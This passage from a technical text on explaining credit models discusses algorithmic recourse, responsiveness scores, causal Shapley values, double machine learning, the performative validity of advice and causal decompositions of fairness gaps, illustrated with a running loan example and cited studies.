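One example is a refused applicant who is 24 and has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one. Two of the three possible reductions therefore lead to approval, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Having a guarantor scores 1 because finding one would lead to approval, and age scores 0 because the applicant can't choose to change it.

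In the loan model, the applicant with no savings, no clean history and no favoured postcode scores 0 on all three features. This is because no single change leads to approval, whether or not history and postcode can change. The scores therefore can't distinguish an applicant who needs two changes from one who has no recourse, and the lender needs the full reachable set to tell them apart.

Of the people refused by the linear model for home-equity credit, 41.0% could get approval by changing one feature, 36.8% needed to change at least two, and 22.2% had no recourse. The last two groups had scores of zero on every feature, but more than half of the people in them could still have reversed the decision.

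Cheon and colleagues compared responsiveness scores with SHAP and LIME by listing up to four features with the highest scores for each refused applicant. The last three columns show how often none of the listed features could reverse the decision by itself:

| Data and model | Applicants for whom no single change works | LIME list useless | SHAP list useless | SHAP list useless, changeable features only |
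|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, linear | 59.0% | 92.7% | 77.3% | 70.3% |
| Home equity, XGBoost | 74.7% | 93.2% | 82.3% | 79.6% |
| German credit, linear | 25.8% | 91.7% | 100.0% | 65.1% |
| German credit, XGBoost | 31.8% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 67.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit, linear | 27.6% | 65.5% | 46.8% | 33.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 24.0% | 41.8% | 43.3% | 30.6% |

The first column explains much of SHAP's poor performance. With the linear home-equity model, no single change would have helped 59.0% of applicants, so any method would have given them a useless list. Among the other 41.0%, who could succeed with one change, SHAP listed a useful feature for about 55%. SHAP did much worse on the German data. About 74% of those refused by the linear model could succeed with one change, and SHAP listed a useful feature for none of them.

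One reason is that applicants could change only 9 of the 36 features in the German data. Removing the other 27 from the lists helped, but about two thirds of the lists were still useless. A feature can be changeable in general and have a large SHAP score, even though no value of it that a particular applicant can reach would get them a loan.

Cheon and colleagues left out every feature with a responsiveness score of zero, so the lists based on these scores contained only useful features by definition. As a result, 59.0% of the people refused by the linear home-equity model got no list. The paper suggests withholding explanations from people with fixed refusals and notifying developers or regulators instead. A US lender can't simply do that, because the law entitles these people to reasons too. It could send the reasons as usual and separately tell applicants what would change the decision,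 or that nothing would.

Even knowing which feature to change may not give an applicant enough to act on. In a further test on the Give Me Some Credit data, Cheon and colleagues did not divide the continuous features into ranges. For each refused applicant, they drew 500 attainable changes to each changeable feature. If at least 1% of the possible changes to a feature worked, the chance of drawing none of those would be less than 1%.

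The XGBoost model refused one applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. It would have approved them at 66%, refused them at 55%, and approved them again below about 50%. An applicant told only to reduce their credit use could easily reduce it by the wrong amount. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, would have to earn at least 581 less to get approved by changing income alone. Fewer than 7% of the lists from SHAP and LIME included any feature that would reliably lead to approval if changed past some threshold in the direction people would expect.

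The income example is more useful as evidence of a fault in the model than as a basis for advice. A lender that found this fault should repair the model before advising any applicant to earn less. Explanation Cards would also reveal gaps like the one in credit use, because they show the region in which a suggestion holds.

The score counts every attainable value equally, but applicants don't choose at random, and a change that works may be much harder to make than one that doesn't. Cheon and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound because real people face more constraints than the score accounts for. A score of 0 does stay at 0 when constraints remove options, but a score between 0 and 1 can rise. If the 24-year-old could pay off only one loan, the score for loans would rise from 2/3 to 1, because the one remaining option works.

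### What this applicant can do

The smallest change isn't always the easiest, and the easiest change differs from person to person. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, distinguish two kinds of personal constraint. A hard constraint excludes a feature altogether. A soft constraint gives it a weight according to how difficult the person finds it to change, and the program minimises the weighted cost

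$$\text{cost}_u(a)=\sum_i w_{u,i}\,\text{cost}(a_i).$$

Suppose the loan applicant can change all three features, and each change has a basic cost of 1. The two routes to a loan, changing savings and postcode or changing savings and history, then cost 2 each. If the applicant gives savings a weight of 2, history 4 and postcode 1, the postcode route costs 3 and the history route costs 6. Another applicant, who looks after a parent nearby, might rule out moving. That leaves only the history route, however difficult it is, and if this applicant also can't save, there is no recourse.

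Budde and colleagues propose asking applicants about their constraints before computing any advice. Applicants could mark the features they can't change, then rank the others by difficulty or rate them on a scale. The researchers assume people will answer honestly, because a false answer would only get them advice that doesn't suit them.

In experiments on synthetic and real data, hard constraints often made it impossible to find advice that would reverse the decision, or led to advice that would give the applicant an unrealistic profile. Soft constraints caused fewer problems, but the program still sometimes recommended changing the feature a person least wanted to change. There is still reason to ask applicants what they can change, because a recommendation someone can't follow isn't recourse for that person, and a lender that doesn't ask will overestimate how many people it has helped.

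Personalised advice can also put too much of the burden on applicants. Budde and colleagues cite the worry that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often but have the least time, money and support to pursue it. Better advice doesn't remove that problem, and sometimes the lender should change the model instead of expecting applicants to change.

### When the lender doesn't know everything

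All of these methods assume that the lender has the applicant's full details. Applicants often start with only the required information, because further documents take time to collect or because they value their privacy. In *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026) study which missing detail to request next. Earlier methods requested whichever detail would most improve the prediction. Their method also takes into account whether a detail would reveal new recourse.

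The loan model shows why the two aims differ. Knowing only that the applicant has no savings, the lender can already refuse, and if it cares only about the decision, it would check nothing else. But saving would be enough to get the loan if the applicant has a clean history, and would not be enough if they have neither a clean history nor a favoured postcode. The applicant could find out which is true from one more document.

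The lender could also give advice early and state how likely it is to be right. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, "save more" would work for the 75% of applicants without savings who have a clean history or a favoured postcode. Galwaduge and Samarabandu use past cases to calculate guarantees of this kind, and work out how many cases a lender needs. On seven public datasets from finance and medicine, their method needed substantially fewer features than existing methods, with similar accuracy.

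### Gaming and secrecy

Lenders may worry that applicants who know what to change will change it without becoming more likely to repay. In the loan model, someone who has savings but has missed payments could rent a room in the favoured postcode. Keeping the rule secret would make this less common, but the underlying problem is that the rule rewards a postcode.

Kothari and colleagues point out that a lender can use reachable sets to search for such weaknesses. The lender would include only manipulations in the action set, such as a change of address, and check whether any of them leads to approval. In content moderation, the operator often wants a fixed decision, because a spammer shouldn't be able to get a message through by altering a few words. The same audit could help a lender decide which features to drop. The experts who reviewed the lender's past applications had already concluded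 that it should require both savings and a clean history, and under that rule an applicant has no reason to rent the room.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu expect their method to reduce gaming because it selects features that are more relevant to the decision. That should exclude some arbitrary features, but a feature can be a good predictor and still be easy to fake. For example, reliable borrowers might tend to hold a certain kind of account that anyone could open.

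Disclosure can also expose the model to competitors. Suppose the lender describes both routes to a loan to the applicant who has none of the three features. Anyone who knows that these features never count against an applicant can then work out the entire rule. But the applicant's SHAP scores can reveal the rule too, so sending attributions instead of recourse doesn't necessarily protect the lender. With a large model, one suggestion reveals little, but a competitor who collected thousands could train a copy on them.

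In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court. That authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see.

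## Estimating causes in the world, not only in the model

A lender uses its model to predict repayment, but some actions change the prediction without changing whether the borrower repays. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, describe a hospital that uses visitors' symptoms to predict whether they have Covid. Taking cough drops may change a visitor's prediction, but it doesn't change whether they are infected.

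One can find out what changes a model's output by running the model on other inputs, but finding out what changes the outcome itself, such as infection or repayment, requires assumptions about the process that generated the data.

### Interventions and confounding

A structural causal model writes these assumptions as equations, one for each variable. In the notation of Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, each equation has the form

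$$V_i\leftarrow f_i\bigl(\mathrm{pa}(V_i),\,U_i\bigr),$$

where pa(Vᵢ) are the direct causes of Vᵢ among the variables in the model and Uᵢ stands for everything else that affects it. The model also needs a probability distribution for the U's. A causal graph leaves out the equations and just draws an arrow from each cause to its effect.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from observing that X = x, because an observation is also evidence about whatever caused X.

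Suppose that half of all borrowers have a steady job. Of those with a steady job, 80% have savings and 90% repay. Of the others, 20% have savings and 50% repay. Savings make no difference to repayment. A lender would still see that 82% of borrowers with savings repay, compared with 58% of those without, and could sensibly use savings to predict repayment. But if someone gave every borrower savings, 70% would repay, the same as before. The steady job is a confounder, a common cause of savings and repayment.

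### A useful feature with no connection to the outcome

Even a model that predicts perfectly can rely on a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. Let y be the outcome and n some noise that is independent of it. The model receives two features:

$$x_1=y+n,\qquad x_2=n.$$

The model x₁ − x₂ always equals y. Subtracting x₂ removes the noise from x₁, although x₂ alone carries no information about y.

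Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, use the same example with a sign reversed and call features like x₂ suppressor variables. In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading.

Suppose y and n both average zero, and a patient has y = 2 and n = 3. The features are then 5 and 3, and SHAP gives +5 to x₁ and −3 to x₂ if it lets unknown features vary independently of the known ones. If it instead lets them vary as they do among patients with the same known values, and y and n are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the scores are 2.25 and −0.25. The suppressor, x₂, still gets a nonzero score. According to Haufe and colleagues, Integrated Gradients, LIME and counterfactual explanations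 also give importance to suppressors. Reading the linear model's weights directly has the same problem.

A common test of an attribution is to remove a high-scoring feature and check whether the model gets worse. That test wouldn't catch the problem, because the model does get worse without x₂. The scores are right about the model, but they would mislead a doctor using them to look for causes of the disease.

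Changing x₂ alone would also change the model's output, but nobody can change x₂ alone in the world if it is a cause of x₁. An increase in n raises both features equally and leaves the output at y.

### What SHAP suggested about subscriptions

Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that business researchers increasingly use explanations of a model to draw conclusions about the data behind it. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* (Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong. Scott Lundberg, who co-invented SHAP, is a co-author.

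They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so they knew the true effect of everything. They trained XGBoost to predict renewals from eight features, leaving out two that a real company couldn't easily measure: how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer runs into. These are five of the eight features:

| Feature | Effect on renewal suggested by SHAP | True effect | What explains the result |
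|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Negative | Small, positive | Sales staff give bigger discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Advertising spending | Positive | None | The company spends more on heavy users and soon after upgrades |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Customers who need the product report more of the bugs they meet |
| Sales calls | Positive, but too small | Positive | Another feature, interactions with the customer, gets part of the credit |
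| Regional economy | Positive | Positive | It is unrelated to the other features and to customers' needs |

SHAP ranked discounts, advertising and bug reports as the three most important features, but the causal effects its values suggested were wrong for all three. The model is still useful for forecasting revenue, since customers who report bugs are more likely to renew.

An analyst would probably question the result for bugs, because adding bugs is an implausible way to keep customers. The advertising result is more dangerous because it is plausible. Dillon and colleagues point out that a company could easily raise its advertising budget and discover the mistake only when renewals failed to rise.

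### Double machine learning

For advertising, the company has measured all the confounders, so it can correct the mistake with data it already has. Double machine learning does this in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spending from the possible confounders, and subtract the prediction from the actual spending. What remains is the spending that the confounders don't account for.
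2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders, and subtract that prediction too.
3. Regress the remainder for renewal on the remainder for spending. The slope estimates the causal effect.

To see why this works, write T for spending, Y for renewal and X for the confounders, and suppose that

$$Y=\theta T+g(X)+\varepsilon,$$

where θ is the effect we want, g can be any function and ε is noise that is unrelated to T and X. Averaging over customers with the same X gives E[Y | X] = θE[T | X] + g(X). Subtracting this from the equation removes g:

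$$Y-\mathbb E[Y\mid X]=\theta\bigl(T-\mathbb E[T\mid X]\bigr)+\varepsilon.$$

Machine learning is needed only to estimate the two averages, and any kind of model can do this. Software normally trains these models on some customers and calculates the remainders for others, so that overfitting doesn't distort the remainders.

The same method works for the borrowers with and without steady jobs, provided that the lender knows who has one. People with steady jobs have a predicted repayment rate of 90%, and they repay at that rate whether or not they have savings. Everyone else has a predicted rate of 50%, and they also repay at that rate with or without savings. The remainder for repayment is therefore zero on average whether or not someone has savings. The estimated effect of savings is zero, compared with a gap of 24 percentage points in the raw comparison.

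Dillon and colleagues correctly found no evidence that advertising had an effect (p = 0.85). The method failed for discounts. It estimated a large negative effect even after they controlled for all seven other features, because none of those features measures how much a customer needs the product. *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025) reports that controlling for several confounders gave the correct sign of an effect in real sales data.

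When an important confounder is missing from the data, the company needs a source of randomness. The most reliable option is to give discounts at random and compare renewals. If it can't do that, it might send a random group of customers an email encouraging them to try a feature, or compare customers just above and below the cut-off for an offer.

Choosing controls also requires causal knowledge. Sales calls lead to more interactions, so controlling for interactions removes the part of the calls' effect that occurs through them. Dillon and colleagues recommend controlling for a feature when in doubt, because an unnecessary control tends to hide an effect, whereas omitting a necessary one can make a nonexistent effect appear.

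This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the suppressor example is an exception. In that example, x₂ has no effect on y, but among patients with the same x₁, a higher x₂ always means a lower y. Double machine learning with x₁ as a control would therefore estimate an effect of −1. The mistake is controlling for x₁, which is a common effect of x₂ and y rather than a common cause.

### Shapley values with a causal model

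Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions about the origin of the data, which people rarely state. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, include such assumptions in the function v:

$$v(T)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_T=x_T)\bigr].$$

Ordinary SHAP and its causal version can both set the known features to the applicant's values. Ordinary SHAP then varies the other features as if those values had no effect on them, while the causal version accounts for those effects.

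For the loan model, suppose from here on that a year of saving restores a clean payment history. Anyone with savings then has a clean history, and suppose that half of the people without savings have one too. Savings and a favoured postcode are each as likely as not, so the average approval is 1/2. For an approved applicant who has savings and a clean history but not the postcode, the scores are:

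| | Savings | History | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 5/12 | 5/48 | −1/48 |
| Causal Shapley values | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The causal version attributes the whole effect to savings because saving leads to the clean payment history. This is more useful to someone deciding whether to save, but less useful to an auditor who wants to know what the lender's program checks, since the program does check payment history.

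The method needs at least a causal ordering of the features and an assumption about which of them share hidden causes. It still explains the model's output, not the outcome. In the suppressor example, if x₂ causes x₁, the patient's causal Shapley value for x₂ is −1.5. This is closer to zero than SHAP's −3, but the true effect of x₂ on y is zero.

### One action instead of two

According to a counterfactual explanation, the applicant with no savings, no clean payment history and no favoured postcode needs two changes. If saving for a year also restores the payment history, one action is enough, because the applicant can't change the history directly but can change it by saving.

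Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, built this idea into the search for advice. They replace the nearest approved record with the cheapest intervention that leads to approval once all its consequences have followed. One of their examples is a person with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender requires

$$\text{salary}+5\times\text{balance}\ge \$225{,}000,$$

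so this person is $25,000 short. A counterfactual explanation would recommend a balance of $30,000 or a salary of $100,000. But suppose that people save 30% of their salary, so that balance = 0.3 × salary + U. The program then calculates the effect of a raise in three steps:

1. Abduction: work out U from the person's current record. It is $25,000 − $22,500 = $2,500.
2. Action: set the salary to a new value, such as $85,000.
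3. Prediction: recalculate everything the salary affects. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total is exactly $225,000.

A $10,000 raise is therefore enough. The paper measures each change as a fraction of the feature's range, and by that measure the raise is about half as large a change as adding $5,000 to the balance directly.

They also tried the method on 50 people whom a model classed as bad risks in the German credit data. Advice that ignored causal effects required 39% more effort on average when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. Nobody followed the advice, though, and the team estimated the causal equations by fitting straight lines to the data, so these figures depend on how accurate those equations are.

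Side effects can also make an action less useful. Plečko and colleagues imagine a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 needs a raise of 0.5 if their spending stays the same. If people spend half of any extra income, the raise has to be 1, and if they spend all of it, no raise will help.

### What can be learned from which data

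Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that when an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee its result for one person without the true equations, however much data they have.

An example from Plečko and colleagues, recast here in terms of loans, shows why. Suppose a budgeting course raises credit scores by 1 on average, and the lender approves scores of at least 1. Without the course, a person's score is U, which is normally distributed around 0. With the course, it might be 1 + U or 1 − U. Someone who scores 0.5 without the course would score 1.5 with it in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the course would get them a loan only in the first case.

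Even a randomised trial can't distinguish these possibilities, because U and −U have the same distribution. One would have to see the same person both with and without the course.

Recourse offers something close to that, since a refused applicant who acts on the advice and reapplies appears in the lender's records twice. The two records aren't a perfect comparison, because other things change in the meantime. Plečko and colleagues use the example of a student who fails an exam and attends office hours before the resit. The score is

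$$\text{attendance}+2\times\text{ability}-\text{stress}+\text{sleep},$$

where attendance is 0 or 1, the other three are standard normal variables, and the pass mark is 1. A student who scored 0 without office hours would have scored exactly 1 with them, if nothing else had been different. But only ability stays the same until the resit. Stress and sleep are new draws, so the chance of passing is 1/2.

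They therefore model how a person's rank changes, where rank means position among people with the same causes. For example, a person's credit score might be higher than those of 30% of people with the same savings. A number τ describes how closely the new rank follows the old one, from unrelated at τ = 0 to identical at τ = 1.

Another important assumption is post-recourse stability. It means that the lasting part of someone's circumstances stays the same and the changeable part comes from the same distribution as before. The assumption would fail if people did better on a test simply because they had taken it before.

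What an analyst can estimate depends on the data. All three rows assume a known causal graph and no hidden common causes:

| Data | Stability needed? | What the analyst can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Many people, each seen once before acting | Yes | The chance of success for any assumed value of τ |
| The same, plus a few people seen before and after | Yes | τ itself, and whether the rank model fits |
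| Many people seen before and after | No | The chance of success, directly from the pairs |

The team tested these methods on FICO's home-equity data. In the single-record case, an analyst can try several values of τ and see how much the answer changes. The other two cases need pairs, which the team had to simulate. With 5,000 single records and 500 pairs, their test could detect when the rank model was wrong. When stability failed, learning directly from the pairs was the most accurate method and the rank model was the least accurate.

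Real pairs would have a further problem, because they come only from refused applicants who act and reapply. The methods can correct for this if the decision to act depends only on measured features. If it depends on something unmeasured, such as determination, the lender will probably be too optimistic about everyone else.

### Repaying the loan or only passing the model

Causal recourse is still designed to change the model's decision. An applicant who has just inherited enough savings but has missed payments on record could game the loan model by renting a room in the favoured postcode. Both a counterfactual explanation and causal recourse would recommend this because it would be the intervention requiring the least effort.

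König and colleagues change the requirement. With Y = 1 for a good outcome, such as repayment, improvement-focused recourse solves

$$\min_a\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\bigl(Y=1\mid x,\,do(a)\bigr)\ge\gamma,$$

where γ is the chance of a good outcome that the applicant wants to reach. The search includes only actions on causes of Y. If regular saving makes people likelier to repay and the postcode doesn't, the program would recommend the year of saving.

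They argue that this is better for both sides. If a lender guarantees a loan to anyone who moves, it must approve people it has no reason to trust. Without a guarantee, the applicant might move for nothing. Any accurate model should approve someone who has actually become likely to repay.

Improvement-focused advice can't replace the reasons for a refusal, because applicants need those reasons to contest it. König and colleagues make the same distinction and accept that gaming a model can be justified when the model's task is morally questionable.

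### Advice that stops working

When lenders retrain their models, the training data includes people who followed earlier advice. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study the effects of this in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. In their example, a company that screens software engineers has learned that good candidates tend to have either a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company could advise rejected candidates to get a master's degree or be more active on GitHub.

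A degree teaches people something about software, whereas GitHub activity is mostly a result of being a good programmer, and candidates can fake it with tools that post changes every day. If many candidates do this, activity stops predicting skill, the retrained model no longer uses it, and the company rejects the people who took its advice. The same could happen to applicants who rent rooms in the favoured postcode.

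Advice is performatively valid if everyone who would satisfy the original model by following it would also satisfy the retrained one, whatever share of the new data these people make up. The paper proves that, without hidden confounders, advice can fail this test only if it tells people to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity, or if the decision or the advice itself depends on such an effect.

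The team compared the three kinds of recourse in simulations with one cause and one effect of the outcome. They retrained the model on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed advice. In a version based on real college grades, the acceptance rate among these people fell by nearly 80% for counterfactual explanations and causal recourse. For improvement-focused recourse, it didn't fall in any of the simulations. The team set up the simulations so that the effect was easier to change than the cause, so the results show how badly advice can fail but don't measure how often it fails.

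Another of the paper's examples shows that even advice to change a cause can fail. Half of all candidates have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified. Among candidates without a degree, 45% are qualified, and exactly those 45% are active on GitHub. The company rejects only people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and advises them to get a degree.

The degree helps, but only 18% of these people become qualified, because their inactivity suggested they could not work independently. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the share of degree holders who are qualified falls to about 43%. The retrained model then rejects everyone with a degree, including people who never needed the advice.

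König and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain conditions, such as when the unmeasured influences are drawn again before the person reapplies. If those influences stay the same, it still can't happen in many simple models, including linear ones with additive noise. Otherwise, the only complete remedy is a decision model that doesn't use effects of the outcome, and such a model may be much less accurate.

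People who follow good advice can also fail because of competition, even if the model never changes. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) considers cases where only a fixed number of people can succeed. In its opening example, four people apply for two places and the cut-off is a score of 0.51. The two who fail raise their scores to about 0.51 and reapply, but two new candidates also apply and one of them scores higher. As a result, one of the people who followed the advice fails again.

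Their program uses trial and error in a simulation to learn what score to recommend, so that the advice stays valid for a chosen period. It balances reliability and feasibility. Reliability is the share of people who get accepted among those who followed the advice and reapplied. Feasibility is the share of advised people who manage to follow the advice and reapply. A higher recommended score makes acceptance more likely for those who reach it, but fewer people reach it.

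The program struck a better balance than existing methods in these simulations. However, the simulated features don't affect one another, so the program doesn't account for the knock-on effects that causal recourse was designed to include. It also can't create more places, so a lender with a fixed budget will always refuse someone.

### When nobody knows the causal graph

The main objection to all of these methods is that the true causal graph is rarely known. Karimi and colleagues accept this criticism of their work, but reply that it applies to any method that recommends actions. Ignoring causes amounts to assuming that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. For savings and payment history, that assumption may well be worse than a rough causal graph.

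Uncertainty about the equations is easier to handle than uncertainty about the graph. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi and colleagues test two ways to handle it, using a simulated loan dataset with seven variables and a linear lending model. One averages over many possible equations. The other estimates the effect of an action on people who resemble the applicant in everything the action can't affect. Advice based on a single best guess at the equations worked for 19% or 41% of applicants, depending on the type of guess. Averaging raised this to 100%, and using similar people raised it to 93–94%, but the recommended changes were larger. All the simulations assumed the correct graph.

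Programs can also learn a graph from data. *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* notes that researchers often check the assumptions afterwards by adding a random variable as an extra cause, which shouldn't change the result. This check can expose an unstable estimate but not a missing confounder. In the subscription example, adding a column of random numbers would leave the estimated effect of discounts as wrong as before.

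Experiments and before-and-after records are stronger replies because they add new information. A lender could also ask people who know the business. In the subscription example, the company's staff could explain why customers with large discounts tended to leave.

How much the objection matters also depends on what the lender promises. The lender can state which records it would approve, or commit to approving them for the next two years, without a causal graph. But it needs one to tell the applicant that a year of saving will restore their payment history, or to expect that the applicant will then repay.

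## Explaining unequal outcomes between groups

A regulator may want to know why a lender approves one group of people more often than another. Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, apply to the lender in the loan model. In each group, half the people have sufficient savings and half have a clean payment history, and the two traits are independent. The groups differ only in where they live, with 80% of group A and 20% of group B living in the favoured postcode.

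The lender approves anyone with savings and either a clean history or the postcode, so it approves 45% of group A and 30% of group B. Group membership isn't an input, so its attribution is zero. An applicant with none of the three features gets an attribution of −1/12 for postcode, whichever group they belong to. Yet the postcode accounts for the whole gap of 15 percentage points, because it is a proxy, a feature that carries information about group membership.

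If the lender switched to the experts' preferred rule, which requires savings and a clean history, it would approve 25% of each group. This would close the gap by refusing more people in both groups. A rule that required only savings would also close the gap, and would approve 50% of each group. So finding the proxy doesn't settle what the lender should do instead.

It also matters which gap one measures. If the experts are right about who deserves a loan, the original rule gives these figures:

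| Share of applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, among all | 45% | 30% |
| Approved, among the deserving | 100% | 100% |
| Approved, among the undeserving | 27% | 7% |
| Deserving, among the approved | 56% | 83% |

The lender fails demographic parity, which requires the values in the first row to be equal. It passes equal opportunity, which requires this only of the second row, because all its mistakes are undeserved approvals. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, note that a model generally can't satisfy all the main group fairness criteria at once, so someone has to choose between them on ethical grounds.

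### Dividing up the gap

Shapley's method can divide any total among features, including a gap between groups. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, replace the prediction for one person with the difference between the groups' average predictions. For a set of features T, the value to divide is in effect

$$v(T)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_T,x'_{\text{rest}})\mid \text{A}\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_T,x'_{\text{rest}})\mid \text{B}\bigr],$$

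where the features in T come from members of the group and the rest come from the population as a whole. In the loan model, v is 0.15 whenever T includes the postcode and 0 otherwise. The postcode therefore gets the whole 0.15, and savings and history get nothing.

A lender that already computes SHAP scores can get the same answer by subtracting one group's average score for each feature from the other's. The average score for postcode is +0.075 in group A and −0.075 in group B, a difference of 0.15, while the scores for savings and history average zero in both groups.

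Begley and colleagues tested the method on census data, with a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The average prediction was 0.193 higher for men than for women. They then retrained the model so that its output no longer depended on sex. The score for sex fell to zero, but the gap fell only to 0.184, and the two models agreed on more than 98% of people. The scores for marital status and family relationship rose because the new model used those features as proxies for sex.

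Amri-Jouidel and colleagues studied a different gap in the same data. Among people who really did earn more than $50,000, their model identified women 24 percentage points less often than men. They first split the model's overall success rate between the two sexes and then split each share among four features. Converted into percentage points, the contributions to the gap were:

| Feature | Contribution |
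|---|---|
| Age | +22 |
| Weekly hours | +14 |
| Years of education | +3 (not significant) |
| Marital status | −15 |

Marital status narrowed this gap, whereas Begley and colleagues found that it was a major contributor to the gap they measured. The results are compatible because the two teams used different models and measured different gaps, but any claim that marital status is a source of unfairness has to specify the gap. The result also depends on the rule for dividing credit among features. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tried four alternatives to the Shapley value, and under one of them marital status made no significant difference.

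They then applied a standard correction, which left no significant gap. Their figures imply that the model's success rate rose from about 60% to 66% for women and fell from about 84% to 69% for men. As with the stricter loan rule, most of the change came from treating the better-off group worse.

The total can also be zero because large contributions cancel. If 75% of group B had savings instead of half, the lender would approve 45% of both groups, although the postcode would still count heavily against group B. A lender that checked only approval rates would miss the postcode's effect.

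### Would the decision have been the same?

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define fairness for one person at a time. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Write Ŷ for the decision, G for the group and X for the other features. For every decision y and every other group g′, the condition is

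$$P\bigl(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow g}=y\mid X=x,G=g\bigr)=P\bigl(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow g'}=y\mid X=x,G=g\bigr).$$

The arrow marks an intervention in a structural causal model, so changing group membership also changes everything it affects, unlike editing one entry on the application form.

Suppose that group membership affects where people live, perhaps through a history of segregated housing. The lender refuses a member of group B who has savings but neither a clean history nor the favoured postcode. The same person in group A would have got the loan if being in that group had put them in the favoured postcode. One possible model ranks people in the housing market and gives the postcode to the top 80% of group A and the top 20% of group B. The applicant doesn't have the postcode, so they rank in the bottom 80% of group B. Three quarters of the people in that range would have had the postcode in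 group A, so the applicant's chance of approval would have been 75% instead of zero. The rule is therefore not counterfactually fair. The rule that requires savings and a clean history is counterfactually fair, provided that group membership affects neither.

The figure of 75% depends on the ranking. It would be 80% if a person's postcode in one group were unrelated to their postcode in the other, and other models that fit the same data give figures as high as 100%. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that observational data and a causal graph generally can't determine such an effect for one person, so counterfactual fairness has the same limit as causal recourse. In the loan example, every possible answer is at least 75%, so the verdict is the same whichever model is right, but in other cases it can depend on the model.

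A model that uses the protected trait directly can also be counterfactually fair. In one example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that uses only the colour of the car will overcharge members of that race. A linear model that uses both colour and race can subtract the part of the preference that comes from race, which makes its prices counterfactually fair.

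Race is a suppressor variable here, like age in the blood pressure example. SHAP would give it a nonzero score. An auditor who took that score as proof of discrimination would object to the fair model and might approve the unfair one.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity. They show that a counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. On several datasets, two simple methods beat three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes that the two criteria are equivalent.

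The loan model suggests that equal approval rates and counterfactual fairness can occur separately. When 75% of group B has savings, approval rates are equal, but some of the people refused in group B would have got a loan in group A. If group membership doesn't affect the postcode and both have a common cause, such as the region where someone's grandparents settled, changing the group wouldn't change the postcode. The rule would then be counterfactually fair despite approving 45% of one group and 30% of the other.

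Kusner and colleagues would reply that the analyst has protected too few variables. They argue that if a person's race is protected, the mother's race should be too. Plečko and Bareinboim object that analysts can rarely measure every such ancestor, and that a definition of fairness should allow for correlations whose history nobody has recorded.

### Splitting the gap by causal path

Zhang and Bareinboim proposed a way to explain a gap in outcomes between groups in 2018, and Plečko and Bareinboim developed it further. They split the gap into three parts. The direct effect goes straight from group membership to the outcome. The indirect effect goes through mediators, which are features that group membership affects. The spurious effect comes from common causes and other background differences.

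One can think of the split as moving from group B's approval rate to group A's in three steps. Let y_A stand for approval if a person's group were set to A, and let W_B be the values that the mediators would have in group B. Then the gap is

$$\underbrace{P(y_{A,W_B}\mid B)-P(y_B\mid B)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{P(y_A\mid B)-P(y_{A,W_B}\mid B)}_{\text{indirect}}+\underbrace{P(y_A\mid A)-P(y_A\mid B)}_{\text{spurious}}.$$

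The first step changes how the lender treats members of group B but leaves their other features alone. The second step lets those features change as they would have in group A. The last step replaces the people themselves with members of group A. The intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the difference between the two observed rates. (Plečko and Bareinboim define the last two effects in the opposite direction and subtract them.)

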